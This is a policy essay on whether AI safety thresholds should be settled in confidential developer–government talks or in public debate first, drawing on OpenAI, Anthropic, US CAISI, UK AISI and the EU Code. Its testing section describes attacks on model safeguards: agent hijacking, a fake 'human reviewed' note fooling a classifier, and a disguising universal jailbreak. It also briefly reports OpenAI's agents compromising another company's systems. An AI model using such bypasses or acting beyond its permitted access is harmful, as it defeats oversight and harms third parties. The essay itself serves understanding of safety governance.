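# Agreeing AI safety thresholds in private: confidential talks between frontier developers and governments before public disclosure

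## Safety thresholds and the three ways of settling them

A safety threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which an AI model requires safeguards, review or a halt to release. Many of the thresholds now in use come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. They typically publish their thresholds in a safety framework, along with what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December.

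Governments have a stake in where safety thresholds are set because the hazards include biological weapons and attacks on critical computer systems. They also have knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI, for instance, leaves nuclear weapons off its main list of tracked capabilities partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. Developers know what their unreleased models can do before anyone else does. Each side therefore needs information from the other, some of it secret. The dispute is over whether the two should settle a threshold in confidential talks, whether outsiders should debate it publicly before it is settled, or whether one party should publish a threshold and let the others respond.

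### The parts of a threshold

A threshold has four parts: a hazard, a measure, a level, and an action that follows once something reaches the level. For the English drink-driving limit, the hazard is a crash, the measure is alcohol in the breath, the level is 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres, and the action is prosecution. Two police officers with working instruments will nearly always agree on whether a driver is over the limit. AI thresholds have the same four parts, but each part requires judgement.

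One example is the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company applied to a model, Astra, in the summer of 2026. The threshold addresses the risk that a single actor could find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, and so break into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Even applying these criteria is a matter of opinion. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research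 list without thresholds, but someone else could apply the same criteria and keep both.

The measure begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, and experts can then probe further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this process for Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have contained the answers, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. Under the framework,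 the decision rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than on any one score. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools may draw out more.

The Critical threshold is defined in words, without figures. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't specify a number for "many". OpenAI's public account describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system, and the company concluded from its whole investigation that Astra qualified. A stricter reader could have asked for more. In a critique,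 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentator found the Critical threshold extremely high and the lower cyber threshold, called High, rather vague.

The prescribed action is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI acted in stages. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused uses of Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, describes a further two-week pause in some training, prompted partly by a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August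 28. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later, with access to the most advanced cyber functions limited to selected users.

That sequence depended on what counted as "sufficient". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company could cite evidence, such as Astra's refusal of 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI chooses the pass mark for each safeguard as it plans a deployment, and the same outside critic could not tell what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without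 comparable protections, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### Why agreement on a number can leave the answer open

People use the word "threshold" for several different things, which causes a lot of confusion. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold concerns how much harm is tolerable, given who can use the model and what protections surround it. A safeguard requirement states which protections must be in place. In September, OpenAI held that Astra was above a capability threshold and, because of its safeguards, within tolerable risk. Those two claims are consistent, but a government official who took "Critical" to mean "too dangerous to release" would have thought they contradicted each other.

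Anthropic has moved between these forms. Its original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, paired each capability level with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists capability thresholds, but it also lists what the company plans to do alone and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it uses this looser form because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

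Even a numerical threshold can be hard to interpret. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company will consider it met if, among other possibilities, it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities. The policy gives an example in which, in a normal year, computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 2 × 9 = 18 times.

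Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's change log that the previous wording of the doubling threshold could have meant either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. These are different measures, since twice the research effort need not yield twice the progress. Anthropic chose the pace of progress in April 2026. Anyone applying the rule must still estimate how fast AI would have advanced without much help from AI, and judge whether it is plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

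*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave two different answers within two days about whether it had met this threshold. In the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. In a filing the next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the safety report is about a single model. A government could therefore agree with a developer on a threshold's wording and number, but conclude from the current model that the threshold has not been met while the developer says it has.

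Parties can also disagree about the standard of proof. OpenAI tightened its controls on August 7 because it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, but it did not conclude that Astra had crossed it until 25 days later. Two parties who had agreed on the threshold's exact wording, but not on who had to prove what, would have disagreed for most of August.

### What companies and governments promised at Seoul

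The closest thing to an international text on how to set thresholds is a set of voluntary commitments signed by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, at an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies are to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. These should be "defined with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", meaning the governments of the countries where the companies are headquartered. Companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. In the extreme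 case, they promise not to develop or deploy a model at all.

The commitments cover secrecy in a separate clause. Companies are to be transparent with the public about all this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They "should still share" the withheld information in more detail with trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate".

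So the signatories accepted both a private channel and a public document. They did not say which comes first, what happens if a government objects to a proposed threshold, or whether its input has to be more than a conversation. The UK government said in its press release that it expected companies to take that input before releasing their thresholds ahead of the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

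A day after the companies made their commitments, governments followed with the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They named two groups of dangerous capability, which were helping non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, for instance by deception or by a model copying itself without permission. They did not name cyberattack, the field in which OpenAI first declared a model Critical two years later. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the statement as countries agreeing for the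 first time to develop shared risk thresholds, which is much firmer than the ministers' own wording.

The Seoul summit led to no shared threshold. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a general declaration that set none, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it. Companies got further with their safety frameworks, which GovAI credits as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But Anthropic and OpenAI had begun this practice before Seoul, so the summit at most helped it spread. The United States later arrived at its own threshold, the classified cyber line under Executive Order 14409 of 2026, through talks with developers and without the other Seoul governments.

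### Three arrangements

What separates the possible procedures is the order in which agreement, argument and publication happen.

| Arrangement | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation-first | Developer and government agree in confidence | They publish the threshold, or keep it secret | Outsiders argue over it, if they learn of it |
| Debate-first | Outside parties argue in an open process | Those with the authority to decide settle the threshold | They publish the settled text |
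| Disclosure-first | A developer or agency publishes its threshold and reasons | Others respond to the text | The parties agree, revise it or stay apart |

Under consultation-first, the public sees a threshold only after the developer and the government have committed to it, or never sees it. Under debate-first, outsiders take part before anyone has settled anything. They also take part early under disclosure-first, but they respond to a draft that one side wrote and may already be following.

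Real cases mix these orders because settling a threshold and applying it are separate steps. OpenAI took the disclosure-first route when it published its Critical threshold long before Astra existed. When Astra came close to that threshold, the company announced that it would work with government agencies to test the model, and such testing usually happens in private. The label for an arrangement should therefore depend on how the parties settled the threshold.

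### Who can stop a release

Three government bodies appear repeatedly in the talks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

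Only the European body has legal force behind it, because the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU market. CAISI and UK AISI can test, advise and warn, but neither has a statutory power to block a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for such a power at the end of November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with regulators able to block both commercial releases and internal training. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover Californian and European requirements, and left the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. Unlike a European order, a threshold agreed with CAISI or UK AISI therefore depends on the developer's continued consent.

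### Judging whether an arrangement has worked

The same tests apply to all three arrangements. The parties have to agree on all four parts of the threshold, because a common level is of little use if they measure it differently. They then have to get the same answer when they apply it to a real model, which Anthropic's "double the rate of progress" would have made difficult. They also have to stand by the threshold after rivals, critics and legislators have read it, and whether they would is unknown while it stays secret.

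The remaining test is whether the threshold applies early enough to prevent severe harm without delaying models that pose little danger. Agreement alone cannot show this, because a developer eager to launch and a government eager for its industry to stay ahead may both accept a threshold that is too high, and the people who would bear the harm take no part in the talks. People can also settle on a bad threshold in open debate, even when many take part. Evidence that a threshold is good has to come from outside the agreement, for instance from independent tests of models just below it or from the record of what those models did after release.

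## The case for agreeing in private first

Governments and frontier developers already share confidential information about AI models, mostly through pre-deployment testing, in which a government body evaluates a model before its public release. The officials and companies involved in this testing have made most of the arguments for consulting in private first. They usually defend confidential tests rather than confidential thresholds, so part of the case for agreeing thresholds in private is extrapolated from their arguments.

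The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now UK AISI, set out the reasoning early. It described large gaps between what companies knew and what the government knew. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government about their systems, while competition law and intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. The paper suggested that the institute could be a "trusted intermediary". Only governments can run national security evaluations, according to the paper, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

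Developers make a similar case. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) argues that frontier AI development must happen "in close collaboration with allied governments", which have expertise in security and measurement. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds the commercial reason that rigorous testing builds trust in advanced AI systems.

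### How a confidential testing agreement works

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the existing partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

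Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards for testing, because refusals can hide what a model can do. If a model refuses to write an attack on a power grid, testers don't learn whether it could have succeeded. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it to get past progressively stronger defences.

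Testers also receive documents and internal tools. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse. It switched off selected protections so testers could examine the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave testers direct access to the scores from its classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The scores showed how close each attempt had come to getting through.

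Several parts of government may see the results. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for emerging threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

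The developer then decides what to do with the findings. It can patch a flaw, retrain a model, change its monitoring or do nothing. NIST describes the purpose as "driving voluntary product improvements", and the UK Government said from the start that its institute would not take responsibility for release decisions or designate any system as safe.

The public learns much less. CAISI reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on advanced models that remain unreleased, but its announcement doesn't name the models, give results, or separate tests done before release from those done afterwards. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on May 11 that the link to the announcement on the Commerce Department's site had stopped working. The link later redirected to CAISI's own site.

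UK AISI publishes more, though selectively. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it said it keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes a portion of its results, with restrictions on proprietary or sensitive information. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of parliament asked which companies had provided early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give "a running commentary". In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote in September to complain that after almost two months UK AISI had not confirmed a meeting requested in July, though he did not attribute the delay to confidentiality.

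### What the testers found and what developers fixed

The most detailed public accounts of these tests come from the companies that were tested. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one on September 12, 2025, and both government bodies referred readers to these accounts. They are probably reliable about the flaws they describe, since the testers could have contradicted them, but the companies chose what to include.

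CAISI's best-documented finding concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for a person. CAISI discovered two new security flaws and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, which takes over an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product, but it found these flaws while testing the released version.

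UK AISI worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met roughly every week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, its policy enforcement or its classifier training. OpenAI also closed gaps that had let users enter or extract harmful material without triggering moderation. Some of this work took place before each release, but OpenAI doesn't say which fixes it had finished by then.

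According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request) required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The testers found that a false note saying a human had reviewed a conversation could get past an early version, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness. The company reports that testers found vulnerabilities both before and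 after deployment, but it does not say when each one was found.

The tests led to improvements, some of them probably before release, but did not make the models secure. The Star reports that by May 2026, UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including versions of Claude and Google's Gemini.

### The arguments for confidentiality

The best-supported argument in these accounts is that private talks allow candour. A developer that published a list of its model's known weaknesses would help attackers and alarm its customers, but Anthropic gave government testers its records of vulnerabilities and reports on its safeguards. It found that this helped them focus on promising targets instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". In threshold talks, a developer might similarly admit that a model was closer to a dangerous capability than its public scores suggested.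 However, outsiders cannot tell how complete such admissions are, and a developer has more reason to withhold information when it expects a threshold to delay its product than when it is seeking free security advice.

Private talks may also make it easier to give ground, because a public concession can weaken a negotiator's standing with their own side. A company that accepts a lower threshold in public may have to explain the delay to investors, and an official who accepts a higher one may look weak on safety. This argument comes mainly from the study of bargaining and does not appear in the announcements from CAISI, OpenAI or Anthropic, but a dispute in June 2026 illustrates it. After a user got around the protections on an Anthropic model, the White House AI adviser David Sacks publicly accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Any concession by Anthropic after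 that could have looked like an admission. Yet private talks had not solved the problem either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three phone calls with officials in which he disputed that the bypass was a "jailbreak" that would let people use the model without its guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

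Developers want to keep their trade secrets, including a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and evaluators want to keep their questions secret because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" method that runs the evaluators' questions against a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment, without showing Google the questions or the evaluators the weights. Each side then has to trust the other less, but the method doesn't cover the internal documents and prototypes that made the work with OpenAI and Anthropic so productive. Deeper access also carries security risks, and *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, sets them out by type of access.

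The argument for keeping dangerous technical detail secret is hard to dispute when someone could use the detail at once. A working universal jailbreak is as useful to a criminal as to a tester. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticises the US review framework for its secrecy, finds it understandable that the White House wants some evaluation details classified. But this secrecy can end once the developer has dealt with the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their flaws publicly after responding to them, without publishing instructions for an attack. The rule for when a model needs stronger safeguards gives an attacker little help compared with a working jailbreak.

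Governments also have classified knowledge of threats. They may know which groups are seeking a weapon, which step is holding them up and which computer systems an enemy has already entered. A developer can test whether its model explains that step clearly, but without the intelligence it may not know that the step matters. OpenAI's decision to leave nuclear weapons off its main list shows this difficulty. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that frontier testing needs expertise and access that "no state can fully replicate", and calls for CAISI to provide them for the whole country. Governments' classified knowledge is a strong reason for some private discussion of thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. It is a weaker reason for a threshold such as Anthropic's on the speed of AI research, where developers hold most of the relevant evidence.

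Finally, private talks can be quick. Anthropic had daily contact with testers at critical times, and NIST describes the CAISI agreements as flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. Speed matters because AI capabilities can advance faster than a slow procedure can respond. In December 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months (UK Government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). At that rate, task length would grow about 2.8 times during a year-long public consultation.

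Progress has since become faster. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it expected to remain difficult for some time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both breached the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The simulation had no human defenders, and UK AISI had removed the models' usual safeguards, but the institute treats the result as a minimum estimate of their ability. A threshold tied to that test would have been out of date the first time it was used, no matter who had agreed to it. Private talks would have helped only if the parties could replace the measure as quickly as they had chosen it.

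### Testing a model is different from agreeing a threshold

A government can test a model for months without agreeing with its developer about when the model would be too dangerous to release. Testing provides evidence about capabilities and safeguards. A threshold also needs a set level and an action to take when a model reaches it, and under these testing agreements the developer still chooses both unless a law or a separate agreement sets them.

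There seems to be no public case in which joint testing changed a threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports one in its account of working with CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic comes closest, saying that the testers' view of "evidence requirements" helped it see where its threat models needed more support. That could affect how much proof Anthropic demands before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, but the company doesn't say it changed a requirement as a result.

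The June dispute shows that testing can leave important questions unsettled. Anthropic had worked with CAISI for nearly two years, and CAISI's testers had spent part of that time breaking Anthropic's safeguards. The company and the White House still disagreed about whether a particular bypass was serious enough to justify restrictions. They needed to agree on what counted as serious and how to respond, and finding more vulnerabilities would not have resolved either question. The classified cyber threshold that the United States adopted later that year came from separate negotiations.

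Still, testing may make later agreement easier. Officials who have examined several models can propose a measure that works in practice, and developers who have seen the government handle secrets well have more reason to share them again. Testing is therefore good preparation for private consultation before disclosure, but only indirect evidence that such consultation produces good thresholds.

### How far the arrangements depend on political goodwill

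The American agreements have survived a change of president, though the Trump administration renegotiated them. It also renamed CAISI's predecessor, which the Biden administration had created, and gave it new directives. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the body continued testing, although many had expected it to turn from AI safety towards accelerating AI. Chris Fall became director shortly before the May agreements, after the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, who had held the post for four days.

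UK AISI is more exposed because it needs American companies' consent and the American government's tolerance. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving UK AISI access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne's committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

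Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which is consistent with that policy if American testers had gone first.

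British ministers responded with more private talks. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a speech in which Narayan described weeks of discussions with the US government and developers, including a gathering in Scotland and meetings at the UN General Assembly, to "retain access" for UK AISI. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

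Narayan announced the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. That was weak evidence of a reversal, since Gemini is Google's model and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The results UK AISI published on December 1 are better evidence, because they cover GPT-6.2 Astra with its usual protections removed. They don't cover an Anthropic model, though the institute plans to test other companies' models.

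The episode partly supports consulting in private first, since quiet diplomacy appears to have restored access within about three weeks and a public quarrel might have taken longer. But Washington made its request without passing a law or publishing a reason, and could do so again. Narayan acknowledged this in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, cautioning that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Even if Anthropic and UK AISI had agreed a threshold before September, the institute could not have checked whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed it.

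## The case for public debate first

Everyone in the private talks described so far works for a developer or a government. But a threshold also determines how much risk other people will bear, including people in countries whose governments take no part. Supporters of the debate-first approach think those people should be heard before anyone sets the threshold, while an objection can still change it.

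The case for public debate first depends on the difference between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Suppose testers agree that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. On average, that means one extra death a year (10,000 × 1/10,000). Experts can check that figure, but whether the model's benefits justify the added risk is a judgement about values, and the developer who profits from the release has no special authority to make it. In 2025, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied this reasoning to the EU's rules, which she said should reflect the interests of "those using and subject to AI products".

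An official can reasonably claim that an elected government already speaks for those people when applying a law that a legislature debated. That claim is less convincing for the American review framework, which the president's June 2026 order says agencies should design "with AI developers". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order mentions no other group, and that the rules may develop largely outside the procedures for legislation and rule-making. But open debate can also leave people unrepresented, because those who take part mostly come from organisations that can afford to send them.

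There are also two practical arguments for public debate first. One is that outsiders know things that developers and governments don't. A hospital manager, for example, knows how long a hospital can run without its computers, which affects how severe a cyberattack would be. The other is that a company will find it harder to disown a settlement if it argued for its position publicly and then accepted the result. The drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best test of these arguments so far.

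### How the EU drafted its code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for the large-scale harms such models could cause. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a developer can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act.

The European Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write the Code. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session on September 30, 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They included companies, academics, campaign groups and professional bodies, and divided into four working groups. The experts also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

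Three public drafts followed. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on November 14, 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on December 19, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on March 11, 2025. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first, 27 days (over Christmas) on the second and 19 days on the third. They sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, in addition to 427 submissions to an earlier consultation. The final Code appeared on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the member states' AI Board then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

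The experts explained many of their changes. The first draft would have required a developer's safety report to match the one it used for its own release decisions. Respondents objected, and the experts dropped the rule, partly because company lawyers might have started requiring strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. This is useful to know about how companies work, though a developer could have explained it just as well in private.

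The open process worked better in another exchange. The third draft let developers reuse safety assessments for models derived from ones already judged safe. The experts warned that defining such models too broadly could "open a big loop-hole", and asked readers for critical feedback before settling the text.

### What happened to the risk tiers

The Code's closest equivalent to a safety threshold is its "risk tiers", the levels of danger into which a developer sorts its models. The first draft required at least one tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. It did not define the tiers, but included a question for readers about whether a consensus on them was forming.

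The second draft came closest to a common threshold. Developers would have had to define an unacceptable tier for every risk they identified, "where possible" on a "fixed and comparable scale" across all signatories. They would also have followed any AI Office guidance on what level was unacceptable, which the Office could have used to set one threshold for the whole industry.

The experts removed the common scale in the third draft, explaining that it contradicted the freedom they had given developers to define tiers in different ways. They also made tiers compulsory only for a selected list of risks, again citing feedback. Developers still had to define an unacceptable tier for each risk on the list. For cyberattacks, the draft gave the example of a model that could completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost,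 though the drafters said they were not endorsing this example.

The final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires developers to name an unacceptable tier. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Read literally, the last requirement would have obliged OpenAI, a signatory, to have a cyber tier above Critical once it had declared Astra Critical. A developer can comply by adding a higher tier, and the rule does not specify which tier is too high.

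Other parts of the final text are firmer. Under the third draft, a developer would compare its model with criteria it had set itself, and the result would "inform" the decision to proceed. Under the final Code, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that understate what a model can do, and it must give the AI Office a detailed justification, but it still decides whether the risks are acceptable.

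The tier rules never included a numerical level of danger. The second draft did contain numerical targets for procedure, such as having 80% of the evaluations for the highest tier meet the state of the art. The experts dropped these indicators from the third draft, noting that companies could game several of them by meeting the target without serving its purpose. The final Code uses placeholders to illustrate one kind of risk estimate, with a probability of "X-Y%" and damage of "X-Y EUR". The AI Act does set a numerical threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Legislators chose that number before work on the Code began, and it determines which developers have extra duties, not when they must stop.

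Nine months of debate therefore produced rules for how developers should set thresholds, but left the choice of thresholds to them. Governments did not gain a say in individual releases either. Developers must describe whether and how outside input, including from governments, affects their decisions. According to the third draft, they had to be open about such input or its absence, but did not have to seek it.

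### Who could reach the drafters

Developers had access to the experts that other participants lacked. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, found that the experts held separate workshops for model developers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told the investigators that these organisations never received the minutes they had been promised.

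Those organisations took part in working groups and large online meetings. They could not unmute themselves or post comments, and had to submit questions in advance through an app where others could upvote them. Campaigners got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said they were told then that only minor changes were still possible. Near the end, developers also had exclusive access to the latest version of the text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

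In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount.

In reply to the investigation, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the experts' own drafts, which list the developer workshops as a feature of the process. A better defence is that developers were the ones the Code would bind, and that the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that, for this reason, the arrangement could be seen as a compromise.

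The complaints also covered the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working on the Code. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they had some influence over what the experts read, but they did not write the text.

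The access seems to have mattered in at least one case. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, and the third draft moved it. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised the experts for leaving fundamental-rights risks off the compulsory list even though the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers them. The experts may have had other reasons, and the identical wording is stronger evidence of coordination than of influence. But the drafts attributed changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, and outsiders could connect this change to the companies only because the investigators had seen confidential lobbying papers.

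Anyone could read and compare the three public drafts, but the process revealed much less about who had asked for what, and its final stage was almost entirely private. More than three months passed between the last deadline for comments and the final Code, with no fourth public draft. The requirement for an unacceptable tier was removed during those months. The Code was therefore partly a product of private consultation on the point that matters most for safety thresholds.

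### Signatures and enforcement

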